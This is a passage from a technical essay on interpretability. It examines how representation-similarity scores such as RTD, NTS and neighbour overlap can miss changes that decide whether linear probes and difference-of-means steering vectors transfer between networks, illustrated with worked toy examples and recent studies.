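With c = 0.1, the bridge grows to √1.09 ≈ 1.044 and the other links stay the same, so L(B) ≈ 19.702. The lift shortens no distance, so the combined table is network A's table. RTD-lite is therefore 0 from A to B and about 0.044 from B to A, which is 0.2% of the tree's length.

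Before comparing two networks, Tulchinskii and colleagues divide each network's distances by their 0.9 quantile, the value that 90% of the distances do not exceed. Here that value is 3.24 for both networks, because the longest distances all run across the outer ring, where the lift changes nothing. Dividing by it reduces the score from 0.044 to 0.014 and shrinks the tree by the same factor.

A small score is not reassuring in this example, because a change that makes no difference to a linear probe scores higher than one that does. Suppose that network B keeps the outer ring flat and widens its radius from 2 to 2.05, instead of lifting it. The concept remains undecodable, with an AUC of 0.5 for every linear score. But the outer links and the bridge all lengthen, and RTD-lite from B to A is about 0.36, eight times the score for the lift. After rescaling and averaging the two directions, the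 wider ring still scores higher, at 0.027 compared with 0.007 for the lift.

The score also does not follow the AUC as the lift grows. Without noise, the AUC is 1 for every c above 0, while RTD-lite before rescaling is √(1 + 9c²) − 1, which rises from 0.00045 at c = 0.01 to 2.16 at c = 1. The score depends on the length of the bridge between the rings, which is related to how much noise a cut can tolerate but not to whether a cut exists.

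Tulchinskii and colleagues also tested their score on rings. They arranged 500 points in one to five rings and compared each version with the five-ring one. RTD and RTD-lite tracked the number of rings almost perfectly. In the lifted example, however, the number of rings stays at two, so a score that tracks this number has little to detect.

### The 2026 variants

Wang and Hu point out that the two directions of these divergences can give very different results, and that the totals depend on the number of inputs and the scale of the distances. Rescaling by a quantile only partly corrects this.

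They deal with the asymmetry by comparing the combined table of shorter distances with a table of the longer ones. They call the result Symmetric Representation Topology Divergence (SRTD), and its version for clusters alone is

SRTD-lite(A, B) = L(max(A, B)) − L(min(A, B))

One of Wang and Hu's tests splits a cloud of 300 points into 2 to 12 clusters placed around a circle. As the number of clusters increases, SRTD-lite rises and RTD-lite falls. Tulchinskii and colleagues had found the same fall and read it as a sign that many clusters on a circle begin to resemble one large cluster, but Wang and Hu treat it as a defect. Whichever reading is right, SRTD-lite on the lifted rings is again 0.044 before rescaling, because the table of longer distances is identical to network B's distance table.

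Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS), from the same paper, addresses the problem of scale by using ranks. One version, NTS-E, takes every link in either network's spanning tree, ranks the links by length in each network, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings, giving a score between −1 and 1. A second version, NTS-M, ranks each link by the threshold at which its two ends first fall into the same cluster. A score of 1 on NTS-E guarantees a score of 1 on NTS-M, but not the reverse.

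Ranking makes the score even less sensitive to the warps considered here. On the rings, the links fall into the same order for every c: the inner links are shortest, then the outer links, then the bridge. If ties are broken in the same way for both networks, both versions of NTS equal 1 for every lift. They also equal 1 for the six inputs on the arc. The links of the spanning tree, from left to right, have these lengths:

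| Link between inputs at | −1.3 and −0.7 | −0.7 and −0.4 | −0.4 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Arc | 0.590 | 0.299 | 0.494 | 0.684 | 0.590 |

The order is the same in both rows, so the correlation is perfect. RTD-lite is 0.042 in one direction and 0 in the other.

This insensitivity is useful for tracing a model's ancestry. Wang and Hu compared 17 language models, including a Qwen model further trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Its similarity to other Qwen models was high under NTS-E but surprisingly low under CKA. Wang and Hu conclude that the order in which clusters merge can survive training that rearranges the geometry. A researcher moving a probe between two such models, however, needs to know about the rearrangement.

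### Trees and neighbour lists overlap

A spanning tree contains some information that neighbour lists lack. Shi and colleagues give an example with four inputs at (0, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) and either (2.1, 0) or (1.9, 0). In both versions, each input has the same neighbours in the same order of distance. The tree always includes the two short vertical links and the shorter of the two horizontal ones, which is the top link in the first version (2 against 2.1) and the bottom link in the second (1.9 against 2). Neighbour rankings cannot determine which horizontal link belongs in the tree, because the two links share no input.

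The order of all distances determines both measures, though neither measure determines the other. If that order is the same in two networks, as it is for the segment and the arc, their neighbour lists and trees are identical.

In practice, the two measures also draw on much of the same information. The tree must connect each input to the rest, and the shortest link available is the one to the input's nearest neighbour, so the tree always contains that link. These nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of every tree. In the pairs of vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, they accounted for about 88% of the tree links that each pair shared. High tree overlap is therefore not strong independent confirmation of high neighbour overlap.

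### Labels and straight lines

All these scores use only two tables of distances, and each gives one number for a pair of networks. But n inputs can be labelled in 2ⁿ ways, and a warp can affect each labelling differently. On the rings, a flat cut separates "right half" from the rest in both networks, but separates "outer ring" only in network B. Because the scores do not use the labels, they give the same value for both concepts.

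The tables contain the information that a flat cut depends on, but ranking removes it. A cut cannot separate a positive example from the negatives if the positive lies on a straight line between two of them. This happens when its distances to the two negatives add up to the distance between them. On the segment, the positive input at 0.1 is 0.8 from the negative at −0.7 and 0.7 from the negative at 0.8, and the two negatives are 1.5 apart. On the arc, those two distances are 0.777 and 0.684, which add up to 1.461, but the negatives are only 1.350 apart. The positive no longer lies on the straight line between them, so a cut can pass underneath it.

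Comparing one distance with another cannot reveal this change, because the three distances have the same order in both networks. The longest is 1.5 in one and 1.350 in the other, and the distance to the input at −0.7 comes second in both. RTD-lite adds distances only along the spanning tree, and it does not compare the combined length of two links with the direct distance between their far ends.

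### Do enough comparisons fix the arrangement?

In a large sample, the order of the distances between inputs places many constraints on their arrangement. With 1,024 inputs, there are about 524,000 distances and 535 million comparisons of two distances from the same input. Soares and colleagues use this point to defend scores based on order. The number of constraints grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of inputs, and under suitable conditions they eventually determine the arrangement up to rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling. Perfect agreement on order would then preserve linear separability.

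In *Recovering metric from full ordinal information*, Le Gouic (2019) considers spaces in which any two points have a midpoint that also belongs to the space, such as a filled disc. He proves that a map between two such spaces that preserves the order of all distances must scale every distance by the same factor. The midpoint of two points is the point that minimises the larger of its distances to them, so comparing distances is enough to identify it. The map must therefore send midpoints to midpoints. Repeated halving extends this to quarter points, eighths and so on, so the map sends each straight segment to a straight segment and keeps its points evenly spaced. Comparing segments then shows that the scaling factor is the same for all of them.

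The argument fails on the arc at the first midpoint. The midpoint of the segment's two ends, t = 0, moves to the top of the arc, at height 0.955, but the midpoint in the plane of the arc's two ends is at height 0, where there are no inputs. Le Gouic notes that the midpoint condition cannot simply be dropped. If a function f is increasing, f(0) = 0, and f(a + b) is never more than f(a) + f(b), then replacing every distance d by f(d) gives another valid set of distances in the same order. For the arc, f(d) = 2R sin(d/2R), which meets these conditions over the length of the segment.

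Arias-Castro's theorem, described earlier, does not apply to the arc either, because it requires inputs that fill a region and a map that adds no dimensions. For finite samples, the theorem gives only approximate agreement. If two networks agree on the order of all distances, the error shrinks in proportion to the largest gap in the sample, which is the greatest distance from any point in the region to its nearest input. In d dimensions, halving that gap takes about 2ᵈ times as many inputs, or roughly a thousand times when d = 10. Arias-Castro could not establish the same rate for networks that agree only on each input's ranking.

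In high dimensions, the order of distances constrains the points' positions far less. Each comparison is an inequality, so a finite number of strict comparisons always leaves room to move the points slightly. When there are nearly as many dimensions as inputs, the points can also move a lot. Shi and colleagues show this with the Gaussian-kernel formula that linked their two contrastive learners. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, squared distances of 0.5 and 1.5 become 1.84 and 2.00. As τ falls towards 0, all distances approach √2, so the inputs become almost equally far apart, yet the order of the distances never changes. The ordinal theorems do not rule this out because they assume a common low dimension, while the new points span as many dimensions as there are inputs.

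### What neighbour lists alone can recover

The theorems above use full rankings or the order of all distances. A neighbour overlap at k = 10 uses much less information, only an unordered list of ten neighbours for each input. Whether such lists determine the arrangement of the points is a separate question.

In 2014, Terada and von Luxburg argued that neighbour lists determine an arrangement up to rotation, reflection, shift and scale, if k grows fast enough with the sample size and the inputs fill a convex region. Arias-Castro remarked that their argument relied on an "apparently incomplete proof" from a 2013 paper by von Luxburg and Alamgir. He proved a related result, but it requires knowing the order of all the distances among each input's nearest neighbours, as well as which inputs those neighbours are. It also requires k to grow faster than √(n log n).

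Hashimoto, Sun and Jaakkola (2014), in *Metric recovery from directed unweighted graphs*, offer a partial fix. They describe the 2013 method as restricted to one dimension, while theirs works in any number of dimensions. It follows a random walk that moves at each step to one of the current input's k nearest neighbours, chosen at random. The walk drifts towards regions where inputs are dense, so the density at each input can be worked out from how often the walk visits it. Where inputs are dense, the k nearest neighbours lie within a shorter radius, so the density in turn gives the typical step length. The distance between two inputs, up to a common scale, is the sum of the step lengths along the shortest path between them.

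The repair is conditional in two ways. It needs k to grow faster than

n^(2/(d+2)) · (log n)^(d/(d+2))

For a million inputs in ten dimensions, this expression is about 89, and it keeps growing with n, so a fixed k of 10 does not meet the condition. The proof also assumes that the walk's rescaled visiting frequencies vary smoothly between nearby inputs, and that this smoothness does not weaken as the sample grows. Hashimoto and colleagues conjecture that their other conditions guarantee this, but they do not prove it. In their simulations, however, the method recovered densities almost perfectly with k fixed at 50, for samples of up to 20,000 points.

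Even a complete proof would not rule out the semicircle. The method adds up short steps through the data, so on a curve it measures length along the curve, which is 3 for both the segment and the semicircle. Neighbour lists would correctly recover what the two networks have in common, but not the bend.

### Local rescaling

If k stays at 10 while the sample grows, each input's neighbours come from a smaller and smaller region around it. Overlap then depends only on how the map between the two networks behaves at very short range. Shi and colleagues conjecture the limit of this overlap for fixed k when the inputs come from a smooth surface of fixed dimension.

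If the map rescales distances near each input equally in every direction, overlap tends to 1, even if the scaling factor differs between inputs. If the map is smooth but stretches some directions more than others, overlap tends to a value between 0 and 1. If network B separates inputs that lie arbitrarily close together in network A, overlap tends to 0.

The reasoning behind the conjecture starts with all the inputs at the same short distance r from a given input in network A. In network B their distances vary somewhat. Let s(r) be the average size of this variation, converted back to network A's scale and divided by r. The share of neighbours lost is then approximately

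1 − overlap ≈ (d/2) · s(r)

where d is the dimension of the surface, r is the distance to the k-th neighbour, and s(r) is averaged over the inputs. Under equal local rescaling, the variation shrinks like r², so s(r) vanishes as r does. Under uneven stretching, the variation shrinks only like r, so s(r) approaches a constant. Shi and colleagues call this derivation heuristic, and a rigorous proof is still missing.

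A flat region that inputs fill evenly gives a simple check of the middle case. In network A, an input's nearest neighbours fill a small disc around it. If network B stretches one axis by a factor q, its nearest neighbours fill an ellipse when plotted in network A's coordinates, with the same area as the disc. Away from the region's edge, and when k is large but still a small share of the inputs, the overlap is the part of the disc that lies inside the ellipse:

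overlap = (4/π) · arctan(1/√q)

A 10% stretch gives 0.97, in line with the approximate formula, and a tenfold stretch gives 0.39. Neither stretch changes which concepts a linear classifier can separate.

Equal local rescaling can change them. Suppose the inputs fill a disc of radius 2 in network A, and network B wraps the disc onto part of a sphere:

(x, y) → (2x, 2y, r² − 1) / (1 + r²), where r² = x² + y²

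This map is the inverse of stereographic projection, which draws a sphere on a flat surface. Near an input at radius r, it multiplies distances in every direction by 2/(1 + r²), which is 2 at the centre of the disc and 0.4 at the rim. If the conjecture is right, the overlap at k = 10 therefore tends to 1 as the sample grows. But the map also sends each circle in the disc to a circle where a plane cuts the sphere, which can make a concept linearly decodable. If a concept is present only in inputs more than 1.5 from the centre, every linear score on the disc has an AUC of 0.5, because each input has an opposite one at the same radius. On the sphere, the concept is present exactly where the height exceeds 0.385, so height alone gives an AUC of 1.

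## What happens to a linear probe?

A linear probe that works in one network can fail in another for two reasons. The second network may have no hyperplane that separates examples of the concept from other examples well, so even a new probe trained there fails. Fixing this requires a nonlinear classifier, a different layer or a different way of labelling the concept. Alternatively, a good hyperplane may exist, but the map used to transfer the old probe loses the direction the probe depends on. A better map or some new labels can fix this.

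A linear probe transferred from the first network to the second by a linear map is still a linear probe, so it cannot outperform the best linear probe trained on the second network. If no hyperplane in the second network separates examples with the concept from those without it, every transferred probe will also fail, however good the map is.

### When the class means coincide

On the flat rings, every linear score for "outer ring" has an AUC of 0.5. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the most common label among its k nearest labelled inputs. At k = 10 it makes no mistakes on the rings, because each point's ten neighbours all lie on its own ring. If two networks have the same neighbour lists, this classifier is guaranteed to give the same answers in both for any concept, but a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum, has no such guarantee.

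Concept erasure edits activations so that classifiers cannot detect a chosen concept. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves the exact condition for a linear probe to learn nothing: no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor under any convex loss if and only if the two classes have the same mean activation, μ₁ = μ₀. A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. The logistic loss, which most probes use, is convex.

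One half of the proof assumes equal means, μ₁ = μ₀. Under a convex loss, the average loss over a group of inputs is at least the loss at the group's average score. The average score is w · μ₁ + b for inputs with the concept and w · μ₀ + b for inputs without it. These scores are equal because the means are equal, so the predictor does no better than a constant that gives every input this score.

The other half shows that unequal means always leave something to learn. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to an input's score is the predicted probability minus the label y, where y is 1 or 0. The best constant predictor gives every input the probability π, the share of inputs with the concept. At that point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

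E[(π − y)h] = −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the means differ, a small step from zero weights towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the constant was not optimal.

The condition gives the right answer for both warps. The values for the segment and arc assume inputs spread evenly along the segment.

| Network | Mean with the concept | Mean without it | Can a linear predictor beat a constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
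| Segment | 0 | 0 | No |
| Arc | (0, 0.912) | (0, 0.456) | Yes |
| Flat rings | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| Lifted rings, c = 0.1 | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0.1) | Yes |

The theorem concerns convex losses, and neither accuracy nor AUC is one, so a vertical cut could classify 133 of the 200 points on the flat rings correctly despite the equal means. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal means do not force every linear score to an AUC of 0.5. For example, suppose four positives lie at 1, 1, 1 and −3 on a line and all the negatives lie at 0. Both means are 0, but scoring each point by its coordinate ranks three of the four positives above every negative, which gives an AUC of 0.75. A fully trained logistic probe would instead output a constant.

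Conversely, a logistic probe can slightly lower its loss on the six inputs on the segment, even though every linear score there has an AUC of 0.5. The probe can use the difference between the average of the two positives (−0.15) and that of the four negatives (0.05).

A concept can also be linearly decodable within each part of the data even when its class means are equal overall. On the right half of the segment, the concept is present below 0.5 and absent above it, so a single threshold separates the classes perfectly. A single threshold also works on the left half, but there the concept is present above it, so the differences in class means cancel when the halves are pooled. He and colleagues observed something similar in four vision models after using LEACE to make the class means of one facial attribute coincide. Across 85 pairs of attributes, the erased attribute remained detectable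 in all four models among images with the same value of the other attribute.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

This kind of cancellation explains the best-known reversal in the study of linear probes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, never a board, but its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

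Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20% at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model and changed only the labels, classifying each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probe accuracy on held-out games rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%, slightly above the best nonlinear result for colour labels, 98.7%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for the new labels, from 90.8%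 at the first layer to 99.5% at the later ones.

The equal-means theorem suggests why colour was so hard to decode. In an idealised version, a disc on a given square adds a vector u to the activation if it belongs to the player about to move, and −u if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc adds u on Black's turns and −u on White's turns, and a white disc does the reverse. If the turns are equally common, both average to zero. A linear probe can still separate empty squares from occupied ones, but it has no difference in means to use for separating black from white.

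Editing the activations along the new direction also changes the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations to change a disc's ownership, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' nonlinear method.

Both studies used the same activations, so the distances and neighbour lists were also the same. A failed probe for one version of a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network has no linear boundary for a closely related version.

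### Exclusive-or combinations

In Othello-GPT, a disc's colour is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two simpler concepts, meaning that the disc is white when exactly one of "mine" and "Black to move" is true. If a network stores two concepts separately, a linear probe cannot normally read their XOR.

Let a and b equal +1 when their concepts are present and −1 otherwise, and let the activation be au + bv for two fixed vectors u and v. The four combinations form the corners of a parallelogram. The XOR of the two concepts is true at two opposite corners and false at the other two. Both pairs have the same mean, the centre of the parallelogram, so no linear predictor of the XOR beats a constant.

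Rohin Shah nevertheless suggested that when a language model represents two concepts linearly, their XOR is often linearly decodable too, even where the model has no obvious use for it. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, thought this implausible and tried to refute it experimentally, but the results, including those from LLaMA 2 13B, supported Shah's suggestion.

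A reply to the post offered a simple explanation. A network may compute one concept slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, for example because both use the same attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). Suppose the direction for a is u + εbw instead of u, where w is a third direction and ε is small. The activation becomes

a(u + εbw) + bv = au + bv + εabw

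The product ab is −1 when exactly one concept is present and +1 otherwise, so the last term is a coordinate for the XOR. As with the lift on the rings, a small nonlinear term adds a new coordinate, and the class means move apart by 2ε. If the inputs form a tight cluster at each corner, their near neighbours stay the same.

The evidence is more mixed than the original result suggests. One commenter tried to replicate it on a different model, using the XOR of a name and the sentiment of an Amazon review. Probe accuracy was above 90% for each feature alone but at most 75% for their XOR. A linear boundary that separates one corner of the parallelogram from the other three classifies three of the four corners correctly, so 75% accuracy does not show that the XOR has its own coordinate.

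Marks worried that such coordinates would make probes unreliable. If b never changes in the training data, a and the XOR always change together, so a probe for a may partly rely on the XOR. The probe would then be less reliable on new data where b is different. Shah replied that basic concepts vary more strongly in the activations than derived ones, which limits the problem.

The formula above supports the reply when ε is small. If u, v and w are perpendicular unit vectors and b = +1 throughout training, the difference of means for a is 2(u + εw). It gives scores of 2a(1 + ε²) on the training data and 2a(1 − ε²) when b = −1. With ε = 0.1, the gap between positives and negatives shrinks by only 2%. With ε = 1, the gap disappears, so the probe can't separate positives from negatives when b = −1.

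### Why a perfect fit proves little

As noted earlier, some flat cut usually fits any labels when there are fewer inputs than coordinates. This also applies to Marks's data, where the probes were trained on 2,400 statements and each activation had 5,120 coordinates.

Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings have a flat cut in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. For n points in general position in d dimensions (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to d + 1 points), the number is

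2 · Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ C(n − 1, i)

where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. The proof adds one point at a time. If some cut that separates the existing points can pass through the new point, a slight shift places the new point on either side, and one labelling becomes two. Otherwise it remains one.

For six points, the formula gives the following counts.

| Dimensions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
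|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellings with a flat cut, out of 64 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 62 | 64 |

Bending the segment into an arc increases the number of linearly separable labellings of the six inputs from 12 to 32, although no neighbour list changes. For four points at the corners of a parallelogram, 14 of the 16 labellings are linearly separable, and the two exceptions are XOR and its opposite.

If n points in d dimensions are in general position, a hyperplane can separate any two-class labelling of them as long as n is at most d + 1. At n = 2(d + 1), exactly half of the labellings are separable, and in high dimensions this fraction drops abruptly as n passes that point. With 4,096 coordinates, almost every labelling of 7,800 inputs is linearly separable, but almost no labelling of 8,600 is.

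A linear probe can thus fit its training data perfectly in two networks even if the concept is linearly decodable in only one of them. Only performance on held-out inputs can distinguish the two cases. Training data can also make a decodable concept look undetectable. As He and colleagues note, a fully trained logistic probe must have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data that LEACE used to equalise the means, so that score is not evidence that the concept is undetectable in new data.

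Some of Marks's probes scored below 50% on held-out statements, probably because the training and test statements came from one small, balanced set. If statements that mention India happen to be true more often in the training part, they must be false more often in the test part, so a probe that learns this chance pattern does worse than guessing.

Even a sound test is noisy when it is small. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use a standard formula for how much the AUC of a useless probe varies around 0.5. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives in the test set, the standard deviation is

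√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋))

With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.058, so it exceeds 0.6 about 4% of the time. Cross-validation, which reuses the same inputs for training and testing in turn, made the variation 17–31% larger in simulations. Treating five reshuffles of the same data as independent tests raised the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to 22–37%.

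### Do nonlinear probes find more in language models?

If language models often stored concepts in arrangements like the flat rings, nonlinear probes should do much better than linear ones on the same activations. The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one hidden layer.

The clearest recent case for a gap comes from Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort. For each maths problem, they took the majority answer from five attempts.

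| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe AUC | MLP probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still present at high effort but has become less linearly separable. The MLP's lead of 0.12 at high effort fits this conclusion, but its scores fall and then rise, which looks more like noise than a steady change. The model also fails on only 8% of the problems at high effort, so the probe has few failures to train on. By the formula above, the score on a test with 460 successes and 40 failures has a standard deviation of nearly 0.05.

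Their other results mostly favour linear probes. Across models and tasks, the MLP had a higher AUC than the linear probe in 3 of 15 comparisons and a lower one in 11. On coding problems at high effort, the MLP scored 0.64 and the linear probe 0.69. When the probes predicted the share of attempts that would succeed on a set of competition problems, the rank correlation with the true share was 0.11 for the MLP and 0.40 for the linear probe.

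Hai and Li compared the probe types more systematically. They tested six models, including four sizes of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for information about gender, race, religion and age. For each model and attribute, 10%, 30% or all of the sentences contained a word that revealed the attribute, which made 72 settings of 300 sentences each. The MLP's AUC was a median of 0.015 lower than the linear probe's. The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and by at most 0.035. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which is also nonlinear, scored a median of 0.068 lower than the linear probe and never beat it by more than 0.005.

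Nonlinear probes could not have improved much on linear ones in this study, however. Linear probes had an AUC of about 1 when every sentence contained a revealing word. Sentences without one had random labels, which no classifier can predict. With 30% revealing sentences, Hai and Li's theory limits any classifier to an AUC of about 0.755, and the linear probes reached 0.67–0.73. They attribute the nonlinear probes' poor results mainly to the small samples, since a flexible classifier needs more data. The experiment shows that an MLP is a poor choice with 300 sentences, but it cannot rule out curved boundaries that a larger sample would reveal.

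Audio models provide a test in which a nonlinear probe has more room to outperform a linear one. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, trained probes on four models to recognise seven speaking styles, such as whispering and laughing, in recordings of the same sentences. They tested each probe on a speaker who was not in its training data. Linear accuracy ranged from 50% to 85% across the 19 layers they compared, against a chance level of 14%. The MLP scored between 4.1 percentage points lower and 0.4 points higher than the linear probe, and 1.0 point lower on average. The test is narrow, with only four speakers, but it gives no sign of style information that a linear probe misses.

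Koduru and colleagues also found that a similarity score can be a poor guide to linear decodability within a single model. In Whisper, a speech-recognition model, the CKA between recordings in different styles stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 at every layer, while linear probe accuracy rose from about 50% to 83%. CKA subtracts the mean of each set of activations before comparing them. If a change of style adds the same vector to every recording's activations, CKA stays at 1, but a linear probe can use that vector to distinguish the styles.

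These results suggest that large nonlinear gains are uncommon for the concepts researchers usually probe. These concepts are a biased sample, because researchers tend to choose concepts with meaningful names and keep the labels that work. Before 2023, the colours on Othello-GPT's board would have counted as a clear case of a large nonlinear gain.

### A map that explains 99.1% and loses the probe

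A carried probe can fail even when the fitted map seems almost perfect. Suppose a team has a probe for "outer ring" on the lifted rings, network B, with c = 0.1. The inner ring has height 0.1 and the outer ring 0.4, so the probe's score is the height minus 0.25. To use the probe on the flat rings, network A, the team fits an affine map from A to B by regression.

The map reproduces B's first two coordinates exactly, because they are also A's coordinates. It cannot predict the height. For every point on a ring, the opposite point has the same height, so height has no correlation with x or y. The best prediction is the average height:

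g(x, y) = (x, y, 0.25)

The usual measure of fit is the share of B's variance that the map explains. The x and y coordinates each have a variance of 1.25. Every height is 0.15 from the average, so the height has a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225. The map therefore explains

2.5 / (2.5 + 0.0225) ≈ 99.1%

The probe carried through this map scores every point as 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. All positive–negative pairs are tied, so the probe's AUC is 0.5.

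The measure of fit is misleading because it weights each direction by its variance, while the probe uses only one direction. The map explains all of the variance in x and y and none of the variance in height, which makes up only 0.9% of the total. If the team rescaled B's three coordinates to equal variance, the same map would explain two thirds of the variance.

A larger lift makes the loss easier to notice.

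| Lift c | Variance explained by the map | AUC of the original probe in B | AUC of the carried probe in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 92.5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 52.6% | 1 | 0.5 |

A map that leaves a share s of the variance unexplained may have lost any direction that holds no more than s. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates of equal variance, the missing 0.9% could be all the variance in 36 directions. The XOR coordinate described earlier holds only 0.5% of the variance when ε = 0.1 and the perpendicular directions have length 1, so a map could explain 99.5% of the variance and lose that coordinate completely.

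On the flat rings, a better affine map would not help, because network A has no flat cut for "outer ring". The same loss can occur even when the receiving network has such a cut. Suppose network A is also lifted, with the same heights as B, and the team fits the map on text containing only inner-ring inputs. Height is then constant in both networks, so the regression cannot determine how the two heights are related. The standard choice is the smallest weights that fit, which gives A's height a weight of zero.

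This map perfectly fits the text it was fitted on, and it explains 98.2% of B's variance around the mean across both rings. But it predicts a height of 0.1 for every input, so the carried probe again has an AUC of 0.5, while a new probe trained in A would have an AUC of 1. Neutral text is not always this uninformative. Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes kept most of their above-chance AUC with maps fitted on neutral text. The risk that a carried probe fails is greatest for concepts that neutral text rarely contains.

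## What happens to a difference-of-means steering vector?

A difference-of-means vector that exists in one network may not exist in another, even if both have the same neighbour lists. Where it does exist, adding it to an activation can flip a linear probe's output without moving the activation near any real example of the concept. Both effects occur on the rings, and related effects have appeared in experiments on language models.

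### A zero vector and a perfect one

On the flat rings, network A, the class means coincide, so the difference of means for "outer ring" is (0, 0) and there is nothing to add. On the lifted rings, network B, with c = 0.1, the means differ only in height:

Δμ = (0, 0, 0.3)

As the weights of a probe, this vector scores each point by its height and has an AUC of 1.

Researchers estimate Δμ from a sample, so in network A they would not get exactly zero. If they draw n inputs at random from each ring, the mean of the n points on a ring of radius r has an expected squared distance of r²/n from the centre. The estimated Δμ therefore has an expected squared length of (1 + 4)/n = 5/n. With 50 inputs from each ring, its typical length is about 0.32, and it is equally likely to point in any direction.

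This vector gets shorter as the sample grows, which would be a useful warning, but many methods rescale steering vectors to a fixed length. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, scale every direction to length 1 and choose the strength separately. In network A, this rescaling turns noise of any size into a full-strength push in an arbitrary direction. A push of length 1 shifts the whole inner ring in that direction. The point on the ring that lies in the direction of the push lands on the outer ring, and the opposite point lands at the centre. Two thirds of the ring moves away from the centre and the rest moves towards it.

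### Carrying the vector back

Suppose the team instead takes the exact vector from network B and carries it to network A. A steering vector needs the map from B to A, the reverse of the map that the probe needed. Network A's coordinates are simply the first two coordinates of network B, so the best affine map drops the height:

g(x, y, z) = (x, y)

The carried vector is then M(0, 0, 0.3) = (0, 0).

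When the team transferred the probe, the fitted map left 0.9% of the variance unexplained, which was a small clue to the problem. The map used for the steering vector explains 100% of network A's variance, but the vector still disappears. The map can't be improved, because network A has no direction that corresponds to height.

The loss is harder to notice when the vector is estimated. From 50 inputs per ring, the team might get (0.3, 0.1, 0.3) in network B, where the first two numbers are sampling noise of typical size. The map sends this to (0.3, 0.1), which removes the part that distinguished the rings and keeps the noise. Rescaling then brings the noise to full strength.

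### Crossing the cut without joining the other class

Steering within network B has a different problem. Adding Δμ to the inner-ring point (1, 0, 0.1) moves it to (1, 0, 0.4). This raises its score under the probe "height minus 0.25" from −0.15 to 0.15, so the probe now classifies it as outer.

The moved point is still much closer to the inner ring. It is 0.3 from where it started and 1 from the nearest point on the outer ring. Its 31 nearest data points are all on the inner ring, so a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 10 would still classify it as inner. A stronger push raises the probe's score but does not bring the point closer to the outer ring.

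| Strength α | Probe score | Distance from the inner ring | Distance from the outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 0 | 1.044 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.166 |
| 10 | 2.85 | 3.0 | 2.879 |

To reach the outer ring, a point at angle θ on the inner ring has to move outwards as well as up:

(cos θ, sin θ, 0.1) + (cos θ, sin θ, 0.3) = (2 cos θ, 2 sin θ, 0.4)

The displacement (cos θ, sin θ, 0.3) has length 1.044 and a different direction for every point. The horizontal parts cancel when averaged over the ring, leaving the difference of means, Δμ = (0, 0, 0.3), which is not the right displacement for any point. No other fixed vector works for the whole ring either, because adding the same vector to every point shifts the inner ring without changing its size, and a circle of radius 1 can meet a circle of radius 2 in at most two points.

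Whether the moved point changes the network's behaviour depends on what the later layers compute from it. They might compare the height with a threshold of 0.25, or they might compute x² + y² from the first two coordinates and compare that with a threshold of 2.5. The two rules agree on every unsteered input, because the height is always 0.1 times x² + y². They disagree on the steered point, because its height is 0.4, which counts as outer, but its x² + y² is still 1, which counts as inner. Steering experiments can therefore show which rule the network follows, while tests on unsteered inputs cannot. Since the network might follow either rule, a probe's reading after steering is not evidence that the steering worked.

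### Separable classes have different means

If the hyperplane w · h + b = 0 separates two classes perfectly, their difference of means Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ cannot be zero. Every positive example has w · h + b > 0 and every negative example has w · h + b < 0. Averaging over each class gives w · μ₁ + b > 0 > w · μ₀ + b, so w · Δμ > 0.

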